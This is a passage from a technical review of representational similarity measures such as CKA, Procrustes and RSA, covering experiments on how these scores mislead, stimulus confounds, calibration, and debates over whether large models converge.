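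On some measures, synthetic data could score near 1 and still encode the cue (attend to color or to motion) less well than the frontal eye field recording did. This happened with CKA and with linear regression that was neither cross-validated nor regularized. It also happened with cross-validated ridge regression at some penalty strengths, even though that measure required predicting held-out experimental conditions.

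In-sample regression starts with a high score on the prefrontal data. The data have 1,080 rows (72 conditions at 15 time points) and 448 features, so by the chance formula the initial noise already explains about 42% of the variance. The failures of CKA and cross-validated regression need another explanation, so Cloos and colleagues examined the order in which the synthetic data acquired the recording's principal components.

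The component with the most variance was always captured first. In a simplified dataset with two components, maximizing angular Procrustes captured the second component fairly early, while maximizing CKA, angular CKA or regression captured it only at high scores. When both components had about equal variance, maximizing the measures captured them at similar points. The real recordings showed the same pattern. Gaussian data with the same eigenvalues predicted the scores at which each component appeared, so the order depends mainly on how variance is distributed and hardly at all on what the neurons encode.

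Angular Procrustes and CKA differ partly because their scales differ. An angular Procrustes score of 0.8 corresponds to a Bures similarity of 0.95, so equal scores on those two scales do not mean equally good matches. Scale doesn't explain the whole difference, because angular CKA uses the same arccosine and optimizing it still captured the second component late. Cloos and colleagues caution that the order in which components are captured depends on the gradient method as well as the measure.

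Some of the synthetic datasets encoded task variables better than the recordings they imitated, and this remains unexplained. Noise removal during optimization does not seem to fully explain it, because deleting low-variance components from the recording did not improve decoding nearly as much.

### Does one high score guarantee another?

Cloos and colleagues next optimized synthetic data for two scores at once to see which combinations of high and low values were possible. For the frontal eye field, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a wide range of angular Procrustes scores. Regression without regularization behaved like CKA. Ridge regression scores on held-out conditions could be high or low regardless of the angular Procrustes score.

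This asymmetry fits the theorem by Harvey and colleagues that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar linear readouts on average. But it comes from one recording and doesn't hold for every spectrum. One counterexample is a representation with one component of eigenvalue 10 and a thousand of eigenvalue 0.1, measured with unlimited samples.

| Components replaced by noise | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
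|---|---|---|
| The thousand small ones | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| The single large one | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Neural recordings usually have a few dominant components, and removing one lowers both scores. In the example, the small components together hold ten times as much variance as the large one, so Procrustes similarity stays high when the large one is removed.

*Contravariance Theory* gives the implication in the other direction, from high linear CKA to high Procrustes similarity. The two results are compatible when the scores are very close to 1, because either score equals 1 only when the two Gram matrices agree up to scale. The eigenvalues determine how close to 1 one score must be to guarantee anything about the other. A CKA of 0.91, as in the first row, guarantees very little about Procrustes similarity.

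### Properties that contribute little variance

RSA studies often test whether a brain region encodes a specific property, such as whether an object is living or lifeless. The researcher builds a matrix in which objects that share the property are similar, then correlates it with the measured similarity matrix. The measured matrix also reflects every other property the region encodes.

This limits the correlation even without noise. If four independent properties contribute equally, the similarity matrix for any one of them can have a correlation of at most 0.5 with the total matrix. If one of two properties has a tenth of the other's variance, it contributes 1/101 of the variance in the total matrix, and its own matrix can have a correlation of at most about 0.1 with the total.

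These limits help explain why RSA often missed low-variance properties in the simulations described earlier. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, which reports those simulations, also tests a method that splits the noisy similarity matrix into separate dimensions and compares each hypothesis with the dimension that matches it best. The method uses cross-validation so that choosing the best match does not inflate the result. With four independent properties, it detected the true ones at much higher noise levels than RSA did. Its advantage was larger with dimensions taken from human similarity judgments, where the dimensions are correlated and contribute unequally.

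The simulated matrices were sums of non-negative dimensions, as the factorization assumes, so its advantage may be smaller on real data. RSA's weakness does not depend on that structure. A non-significant RSA result for a minor property is poor evidence that the region doesn't encode it.

One experiment supports the view that variance is a poor guide to importance. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) connected the first half of one convolutional network to the second half of another through a linear layer, a technique called stitching. They limited the connection to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. The combined network was more accurate when they chose those dimensions by training on the task than when they chose them to preserve as much variance as possible.

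### Moving points without changing the classification

The experiments so far mostly show scores that stay high when function degrades, but scores can also drop sharply when function is preserved. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) copied a representation, shifted some of the copy's samples by the same vector, and compared the copy with the original.

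A long shift affects CKA in three steps.

1. Almost all the variance of the copy comes to lie along the direction of the shift.
2. The Gram matrix of the copy then records little more than which samples moved and which stayed.
3. CKA with the original therefore measures how much of the original's variance separated those same two groups, which is usually very little.

If a share ρ of the samples stays in place and $m$ is their mean in the centered original, CKA approaches

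$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X}$$

as the shift grows.

Davari and colleagues tested CKA on 20,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, split evenly between two adjacent cubes. They moved the second cube in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their relative positions and the cubes stayed separate, but CKA between the original and shifted data quickly fell below 0.2. A shift of 13, about the typical distance between two points in the same cube, lowers CKA to about 0.17. The formula gives a limit of 0.11 as the shift grows.

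Nonlinear CKA with a Gaussian function also fell after the shift, unless the function was so narrow that it compared only very close neighbors. Davari and colleagues consider that narrow version much less informative in general.

They then recorded the last hidden layer's activity for 10,000 images in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and found the boundaries that best separated the ten classes. When they moved the activity for one whole class away from these boundaries, CKA between the original and altered versions fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier could sort both with more than 90% accuracy.

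Moving a single image's representation can have the same effect. As it moves farther away, the score approaches a limit whose average over the choice of image is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X}/(n-1)$. This equals the chance level against an unrelated representation with a participation ratio of 1. For 10,000 images and $\mathrm{PR}_X = 20$, the average is 0.0004.

However, in a direction with little variance, the image must end up about 47 times as far from the center as a typical image before CKA drops to 0.71. At 100 times the typical distance, CKA is about 0.22, while Procrustes similarity, which does not square the variances, is still 0.71. Linear regression can recover the original perfectly from the shifted copy if the original had no variance in that direction. Some networks do produce such extreme outliers, as the section on model size and apparent convergence describes, so this sensitivity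 can matter in practice.

### Editing whole networks

A shift like this doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues used this fact to edit a trained network's *CKA map*, the table of CKA scores between all pairs of its layers. They continued training the network to both reproduce its original outputs and match a CKA map of their choice. The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly.

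| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy after editing |
|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

Training could even make the map resemble a carrot or a Christmas tree, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar, training had moved part of one class far away from everything else, without anyone imposing this subset shift directly.

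Csiszárik and colleagues had run a similar experiment a year earlier with a much smaller edit. They stitched a network to itself with a linear layer that at first changed nothing, then trained this layer to lower CKA while keeping the outputs correct. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy stayed essentially the same. By comparison, CKA at the stitch averaged 0.92 when they stitched networks of this type with different seeds. They also found that the regression score could fall while the stitched network improved. The score had to fall because they started from the stitch with the best possible regression fit, and any training on the task moved away from it.

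*Contravariance Theory* proves that linear CKA can tend to zero even between networks that compute exactly the same function.

An edit can also leave every score unchanged. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and added a loss term that pulled units with the same preferred digit toward the same response pattern. Units that had responded to several digits came to respond mainly to one. Over 20 random seeds, accuracy stayed at about 98.5% and no similarity score changed significantly.

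| Measure | Ordinary training | Specialized units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes, variance explained | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 32% | 28% |

Units in the specialized networks also connected more strongly to units that preferred the same digit. CKA and Procrustes are designed to ignore rotations, and a rotation can turn generalist units into specialists, so these measures could not detect the change. This insensitivity is a fault only if a researcher takes a high score to mean that two networks use the same circuits. The difference on blurred images suggests that the internal organization had a small effect on behavior.

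### Differences that arise in ordinary training

These edits show that a score can mislead, but not how often. Davari and colleagues searched for networks with strange CKA maps, which ordinary training does not do. They acknowledge that many applications may never encounter some of the transformations they studied. Estimating how often scores mislead requires comparing networks that differ for ordinary reasons, such as random seeds or training methods, and separately measuring how differently they behave.

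Ding and colleagues made such comparisons too. For each measure, the table gives the rank correlation between a representation's distance from the best-performing representation and the difference in their performance. The first four rows are for BERT and the last two for an image network, ResNet-14. Projection-weighted CCA is missing from the ResNet-14 rows because the layers had more features than samples.

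| What differed | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film review classifier | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both training seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both training seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed and layer | Classifier for 100 object types | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
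| Seed | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

CKA did best in the tests that varied the layer. Projection-weighted CCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT networks with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA could distinguish the seventh layer from layers three positions away, while Procrustes could do so only at a gap of four or five.

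CKA's tolerance for different seeds was a weakness in the second row's test. The 100 networks performed about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from 0 to almost 60%. All three measures detected some of this difference from ordinary sentences alone, with CKA detecting the least.

The other correlations were low for every measure when only the seeds differed. Ding and colleagues suggest that performance may have varied too little in these tests to give a clear signal. They favor Procrustes because it was never far behind the best measure, but its lead is small. Its average score over all the tests on language models, including the deletion test, was 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for projection-weighted CCA.

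Other studies broadly agree about CCA. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* disables groups of units and measures the change in the network's own performance rather than a separate classifier's, because a separate classifier might use information that the network ignores. Klabunde and colleagues' survey reports that Procrustes and CKA tracked function better than CCA in this work. It also describes a study in which a newer measure, GULP, outperformed both CKA and CCA.

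Two models can have the same accuracy but get different images wrong. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the individual decisions of 19 vision models on 20 datasets. They trained a linear readout on each model's activity and compared the readouts' class probabilities, their typical confusions and the images they got wrong. Linear CKA and Procrustes agreed best with these comparisons. Cross-validated ridge regression, the usual choice in neuroscience, agreed only modestly and did not visibly separate trained from untrained models.

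This is the most direct evidence that CKA and Procrustes reflect behavior, but I have two reservations about it. First, the behavior came from linear readouts, and Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA is itself an average agreement between linear readouts, so some match was expected. Second, the comparison included untrained models, whose behavior differs so much from that of trained models that any measure able to separate the two groups gains an advantage, even if it ranks the trained models poorly.

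The separation of trained from untrained models does not hold for every kind of network. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) compares recurrent networks after different amounts of pretraining. CKA and Procrustes did not distinguish pretrained from untrained networks, but a method that compares how activity changes from one moment to the next did. Under that method, fully pretrained networks were at a distance of 0.34 from partly pretrained ones and 0.60 from untrained ones.

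Ordinary training can also produce the opposite error, a lower CKA with almost no change in accuracy. Raju trained ResNet-18 image networks with a method that favors solutions robust to small changes in the weights, and compared them with normally trained ones. At the strongest setting, CKA with the normally trained network was 0.925 on CIFAR-10 and 0.765 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Accuracy varied by about one percentage point across all settings. But the weakest setting gave CKAs of 0.949 and 0.772, so most of the drop below 1 may reflect differences that would appear between any two training runs.

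Csiszárik and colleagues mention a more serious case from research on networks that learn several tasks in succession. As these networks learned new tasks, their accuracy on earlier ones dropped drastically while CKA remained constant, even though nobody had optimized the networks to manipulate the score.

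## Experiments on how the choice of stimuli shapes the score

A similarity score describes two systems only on the stimuli in the experiment. If two features vary together across those stimuli, a system that encodes one feature can score as similar to a system that encodes the other. Suppose a brain region encodes only the shape of objects and a model encodes only their texture. If shape and texture have a correlation of 0.9 across the images, CKA, CCA and linear regression all give a score of 0.9² = 0.81, and Procrustes similarity gives 0.90.

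These scores assume unlimited samples, so the problem is separate from small-sample bias. Adding more images of the same kind only makes the estimate of 0.81 more precise, and neither debiasing nor cross-validation lowers it. A shuffled control does not reveal the problem either. Shuffling also breaks the link between shape and texture, so with 1,000 images the control would average 0.001, and the real score would look like strong evidence of a match.

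A different set of images can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose another model encodes shape and color with equal variance, and color is unrelated to shape. Its CKA with the region is 0.71, which is lower than the texture model's on the original images. On images where shape and texture have a correlation of only 0.3, the texture model's CKA drops to 0.09, while the other model's is still 0.71.

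### Networks that classify by a single pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call a false match of this kind a "mimic effect" and the dependence of the score on the stimuli a "modulation effect". Their simplest demonstration uses points in a plane as stimuli. One system judges the similarity of two points by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between their directions from the origin.

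Each stimulus set had two clusters of 50 points, with centers 9.9 apart. In one set the centers lay in directions 76° apart, so both distance and angle separated the clusters, and the two systems' similarity matrices were highly correlated. In the other set the centers lay in the same direction, so only distance separated the clusters, and the correlation was low.

Dujmović and colleagues then built the same situation into image networks, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

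1. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-16, on ordinary images and computed the distances between the ten classes in its last convolutional layer.
2. They searched for ten pixel positions, one per class, whose distances on the image had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the distances between classes.
3. They marked every image with a pixel at the position for its class and trained another VGG-16 on the marked images.

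The network trained on marked images classified them perfectly but performed near chance without the pixel, while the ordinary network ignored the pixel. Yet on marked images, RSA between these two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. RSA was much lower when the pixel distances were unrelated or negatively related to the class distances, although those networks relied on a pixel in the same way. On unmarked images, RSA was low in every case.

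The researchers computed the RDMs from the five images per class whose activity was closest to the class average. This choice makes differences between classes dominate the RDM, so it probably strengthened the effect.

The same approach worked with brain data. Dujmović and colleagues took existing recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) for 3,200 images in eight categories, and trained networks to classify the images by a small white patch. When the patch positions followed the distances between categories in IT, these networks matched IT as well as networks trained on unaltered photographs did, even though the monkeys had never seen the patches. The researchers had fitted the positions to the monkeys' data, so an accidental confound is unlikely to produce as close a match.

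In their last experiment, the researchers used images of human and animal faces and bodies, and of natural and artificial objects. They placed the pixels by hand, without fitting the positions to any brain data, so that living categories were closer to each other than to lifeless ones, and faces were closer to faces than to bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched human IT as well as an ordinary network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Color and texture could follow the same hierarchy in natural images, since dogs resemble cats in both more than they resemble ships.

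A high RSA score is therefore possible without shared features. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether confounds explain published matches between networks and brains, but *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) argues that current datasets probably contain such confounds. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) raises a similar concern about scores for how well networks predict IT activity.

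Statistical corrections are of limited use here because researchers can only remove confounds they know about, and natural images have countless features. Dujmović and colleagues instead recommend testing systems on more varied datasets and manipulating the images directly. One option is to choose stimuli for which the candidate models make conflicting predictions.

### Similarity that networks inherit from their inputs

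The similarity of the inputs is a confound that can always be measured. Two nearly identical photographs usually produce similar activity in the early layers of a network, whether or not it has learned anything. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, added strong random noise to the weights of two copies of ResNet18. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of these random networks had a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should share learned features.

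Their correction subtracts the similarity of the inputs from both representations before comparing them. Let $K_0$ be the Gram matrix of the inputs.

1. Find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits the Gram matrix $K_X$. The multiplier is
$$\alpha_X=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_0K_X)}{\mathrm{tr}(K_0^2)} .$$
2. Subtract $\alpha_XK_0$ from $K_X$, and treat $K_Y$ in the same way.
3. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the two remainders and compute CKA between them.

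The corrected form of CKA is called *deconfounded CKA*, which differs from debiased CKA. It gave 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair. For RSA, the correction subtracts input distances from each RDM.

A simple case shows why the correction can change the score so much. Suppose each of two networks has a Gram matrix equal to that of the inputs plus a part added by that network. If the squared entries of each added part sum to a tenth of those of the input part, and the input part and the two added parts are mutually orthogonal, CKA is 1/1.1 = 0.91. Deconfounded CKA is 0, because the two matrices have only the input part in common and the correction removes it.

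In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They counted a pair as detected if it scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. Their preprint reports results for each block of layers. The table gives the percentage of pairs detected, first against networks with noise added to their weights, then against networks with shuffled weights.

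| Block | CKA | Deconfounded CKA | RSA | Deconfounded RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 18 / 88 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 |
| 4 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In the four deeper blocks, no method detected more than 4% of pairs. Cui and colleagues suggest that the networks really differ there, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes.

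The correction helps most when the comparisons use different stimuli. Cui and colleagues further trained a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, then compared each new version with the original on sentences in that language. They expected the similarity to be lower for languages further from English. The rank correlation between similarity and closeness to English was −0.23 for ordinary CKA and 0.72 for deconfounded CKA. Their expectation may be wrong, though, because the original model had already learned from 100 languages.

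The correction has almost no benefit with a single dataset. Cui and colleagues tested whether networks with more similar representations of ordinary images also had more similar accuracy on corrupted ones. The correction raised the average rank correlation between the two kinds of similarity only from 0.139 to 0.145.

The main objection to the correction is that it can remove structure that two systems share. Both may preserve the similarity of the inputs because their task requires it, and if both copied their inputs perfectly, the correction would leave nothing to compare. Cui and colleagues accept that some neuroscience studies should keep this structure, and that ordinary CKA is meaningful within one dataset. The correction also would not expose a network that classifies by one pixel, because a single pixel barely affects the similarity between two images.

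### Equivalent codes with different scores

Stimuli can also make equivalent systems look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study stimuli with a symmetry, which is a transformation that leaves their distribution unchanged. For example, if images appear equally often at every angle, rotating all of them by 30° does not change the distribution.

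Their simplest example has four neurons that encode a direction. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The preferred directions are 90° apart, and the first can be at any angle. One set of stimuli has four directions, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

- If the preferred directions coincide with the stimuli, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the dot product between any two stimuli is 0.
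- If the preferred directions lie halfway between the stimuli, each stimulus activates two neurons equally. The dot product is then 0.5 for neighboring stimuli and 0 for opposite ones.

CKA between these two codes is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.82, although a linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from either one.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version of this equivalence. Let h(x) be a code for stimulus x, let g be a symmetry, and let $h_g(x)=h(g^{-1}x)$ be the shifted code. The theorem applies to tasks where transforming the stimulus transforms the correct answer in the same way and the error measure is unchanged by the symmetry. For these tasks, h and $h_g$ allow exactly the same average performance, provided the readout shifts too. The proof pairs each stimulus x under the original code with gx under the shifted one. The errors are equal, and the two stimuli are equally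 common because of the symmetry.

They also prove that the Gram matrix stays the same for all stimuli only if a single rotation O gives $h_g(x)=Oh(x)$ for every x. Some networks have this property by design, but most do not.

The effect lowers even CCA scores, not only CKA and RSA scores, because no linear map turns one of these four-neuron codes into the other for all directions. With stimuli spread evenly around the circle and codes 45° apart, the noise-free scores are 0.94 for CKA, 0.85 for Procrustes similarity and regression, and 0.70 for CCA.

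Deconfounded CKA falls to about 0.001 in this case. The two codes share almost nothing except the direction, which also makes the inputs similar, so the correction removes it. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove more generally that the correction does not always remove the effect of a symmetry.

More neurons can reduce the effect. If each neuron still responds to half the circle, the normalized dot product between stimuli 90° apart can vary by 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.025 with sixteen. Narrower tuning increases this range again. Training can also leave a network with few distinct neurons. In some networks with 15 neurons, training aligned the neurons along only four directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

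The researchers found the same effect with images. They trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated versions of one handwritten character. The further apart two networks' codes were in angle, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91), but the angle had no clear relation to reconstruction error. Three standard vision models also gave different Gram matrices when the researchers rotated the images, although this test did not show that the codes were functionally equivalent. If a task treats upright images differently from tilted ones, the angle of the code may matter, so a lower score can reflect a real difference.

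### The same features with unequal variance

Two networks can also compute the same features but represent them with different amounts of variance. Lampinen and colleagues found that this variance depends on the mix of training stimuli, as well as on the difficulty of the feature, which the section on variance covered. They trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One easy and one hard feature each appeared in half of the inputs, and the other two each appeared in a tenth. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty.

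Architecture can reverse which features a network represents most strongly. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the color, texture and shape of an object, ordinary convolutional networks represented color most strongly and ResNets represented shape most strongly, though both learned color fastest. With three objects per image and only two possible answers per question, ResNets also represented color and texture more strongly than shape. In some training settings, hard features had slightly more variance than easy ones, so no fixed reweighting can correct every network.

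If color has nine times the variance of shape in one network, and shape has nine times the variance of color in another, the similarity score between the networks depends on the test images.

| Test images | CKA | CCA and regression |
|---|---|---|
| Color and shape unrelated | 0.22 | 1 |
| Color and shape correlated at 0.9 | 0.87 | 1 |
| All objects the same color | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, CCA and regression correctly show that both networks encode both features. In the last row, no measure can test whether either network encodes color.

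The frequency of a feature in the test images has a similar effect. A feature that is either present or absent has a variance proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of images that contain it. Reducing q from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts q(1 − q) from 0.25 to 0.09. CKA multiplies the feature's variances in the two networks, so its contribution to the numerator falls by a factor of nearly eight, even though neither network has changed.

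## Trained networks: model size and apparent convergence

Unequal variance also explains a well-known result about large networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of many widths and depths on small photographs and computed CKA between all pairs of layers within each network. The CKA map looked like a checkerboard in small networks, but in wide or deep ones it contained a bright block, where a long run of consecutive layers had very similar representations. The block depended on network size relative to the amount of training data, since narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

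Nguyen and colleagues used debiased CKA, so the block is not a small-sample artifact. The layers in the block share a single principal component that holds most of their variance, and removing it nearly eliminated the block. CKA squares the variances, so one such component can hide differences in all the others. Suppose two layers share a component with 80% of the variance, and the other 20% is spread evenly over 100 components that are unrelated between the layers. CKA is then 0.64/0.6404, or 0.999, while Procrustes similarity and regression both give 0.80.

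### A few images behind the block

The same researchers later traced the dominant component to a small group of images, in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022). These images had coordinates along the component that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. They had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. Plain images filled with the matching color activated the layers even more strongly than the photographs did.

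Nguyen and colleagues then left out the 10% of test images with the largest coordinates and recomputed CKA. The block disappeared in all three networks they examined, and the first component's share of the variance fell substantially. In one network, leaving out 1% of the images was enough.

These images are also why the layers in the block looked so similar within a network but so different between networks. If 10% of the images dominate one network and a different 10% dominate another, the squared correlation between the two dominant components is about 0.01, so CKA between the networks is close to 0 even if they represent all the other images the same way. Moving a single image's representation by hand can have the same effect, but here the outliers came from ordinary training.

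The similarity within a block may be real. Nguyen and colleagues could delete some of a block's layers with little loss of accuracy, so those layers probably added little. The networks could also be as accurate without the dominant component. Penalizing first components that held more than 20% of a layer's variance removed the block without reducing accuracy, and it made networks with different seeds more similar. Randomly changing the colors of training images also weakened the block. All these networks were large for their small datasets, and the researchers caution that language models trained on much larger and more varied data need separate study.

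### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data, tasks and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reason that a photograph and its caption both record part of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either kind of data should arrive at the same underlying structure. They also argue that training on more tasks rules out more of the possible representations, and that larger models are more likely to be able to express the best one.

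Their main measure is *mutual nearest-neighbor overlap*. For each sample i, one finds its k nearest neighbors in X and its k nearest neighbors in Y, and computes the share that appear in both lists:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the two lists. The measure uses only the order of the distances from each sample, so stretching all distances by any increasing function leaves it unchanged.

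Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another than the weak models were. They then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching images to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbor lists agreed with those of the vision models. Longer, more detailed captions also increased the agreement.

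The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was 0.16. With k = 10, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each sample's ten nearest neighbors. Huh and colleagues leave open whether such a score shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

Other evidence for convergence comes from CKA and CCA. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys many such results, including Kornblith and colleagues' finding that wider networks learn more similar representations. A chance level that rises with width could contribute to such a trend.

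### How width and depth raise a score

Gröger and colleagues identify two ways in which larger models can score higher without being more alike. The first is width. CKA's chance level grows with p/n, and they prove that width also inflates the score of representations that do share something. If each representation has p uncorrelated features of equal variance, and the true CKA is c, the score from n samples is about

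$$\frac{p+cn}{p+n}.$$

With 1,000 samples and a true CKA of 0.25, this gives an estimated CKA of 0.50 for 500 features and 0.93 for 10,000. The image–caption comparison used 1,024 samples, and the widest models had eight times as many features as samples.

The chance level of neighbor overlap does not depend on width. If the two representations are unrelated, each sample's two neighbor lists are random sets of k from the other n − 1 samples. The lists share k²/(n − 1) members on average, which is a fraction k/(n − 1) of each list. For ten neighbors and 1,024 samples, the chance level is 0.01, so the highest score that Huh and colleagues found was about 16 times chance.

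Greater depth can raise the reported similarity between two models by chance. Researchers rarely know which layers should match, so they usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high chance score more likely. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, where layers contained only independent noise, the highest CKA between two models rose as the number of layers in each grew from 2 to 128.

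Random scatter alone adds little to the highest CKA score at typical sample sizes. If chance scores have a standard deviation of 0.001, the highest score among 16,384 independent layer pairs exceeds the average by only about 0.004. In real networks, differences in chance level between layers probably matter more, because a search over more layers is more likely to include some with a high chance level.

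### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for width with a shuffled control, in four steps.

1. Compute the score s for the true pairing of the samples.
2. Shuffle the samples of one representation and recompute the score. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the true score and the shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores.
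4. Subtract the threshold and rescale so that a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the thresholds are about 0.33 for 500 features and 0.91 for 10,000. The correction reduces the raw scores of 0.50 and 0.93 to about 0.25, so it works well here even though the two representations are related.

The threshold for the best score over all pairs of layers comes from the maximum score after each shuffle, which applies the same new order to every layer of one model. In the simulation with noise, this removed the effect of depth, but calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum left some of it.

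At most 5% of unrelated pairs receive a calibrated score above 0 if the samples are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely when there is no true relationship. Grouped samples, such as several frames from each video, violate this condition, so Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling them in ways that preserve the groups.

The rescaling is less accurate when the two participation ratios differ. Suppose one system has 20 equal components and shares all of them with a system that has 500. The true CKA is 0.20, but with 1,000 samples the calibrated score is about 0.18. The rescaling sets the maximum score at 1, which these two systems could never reach.

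### Comparison with the corrected versions of CKA

In simulations with 1,024 samples, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, with and without a shared signal. Both remove the contribution of the diagonal of the Gram matrices, calibration by shuffling and debiasing by formula. Calibration also works for measures that have no such formula, but each shuffle adds computation.

The version by Chun and colleagues, which also corrects for having few neurons, stayed near its maximum at every width when there was a shared signal, far above the other two. It fluctuated widely around zero when there was none. Gröger and colleagues explain that this version corrects for dependence between features, which their simulated data did not have.

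The disagreement makes sense if the measures estimate different quantities. The correction by Chun and colleagues treats the features as a sample from a larger population, so it removes noise that is independent in each feature. If both systems share the remaining signal, the correct value is close to 1. If there is no signal, the numerator and denominator are both near zero and the ratio is unstable. For a trained network with all its units available, debiased or calibrated CKA is usually the relevant choice.

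### The convergence trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image–caption comparison with 204 pairs of models, again taking the best score over all layers. For each measure, the table gives the correlation between the score and the language model's capability rank.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian function | 0.83 | 0.35 |
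| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in global measures became much weaker, but the trend in neighbor overlap barely changed. Comparisons between language models and video models gave a similar result, although neighbor overlap increased clearly only with the larger video models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods rather than a shared global geometry.

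All 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance on both global and local measures, so the dispute is about whether similarity increases with capability. A correlation of 0.45 is also not obviously zero. The Procrustes result comes from a smaller set of 48 pairs, on which the correlation for linear CKA fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

The drop in the trend for debiased CKA from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration is puzzling. Debiased CKA averages exactly zero under shuffling, and with 1,024 samples its standard deviation is only 0.0014, so calibration should hardly affect the trend. In similar experiments, *From Plato to Aristotle* found that calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by at most 0.06. Removing an average chance score therefore doesn't explain the drop.

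### Did the search over layers remove the trend?

*From Plato to Aristotle* replies to Gröger and colleagues that calibrating the maximum can itself remove a trend, because the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold. The table shows the trend in CKA within four families of language models, measured as the rank correlation between score and model size, averaged over the vision models.

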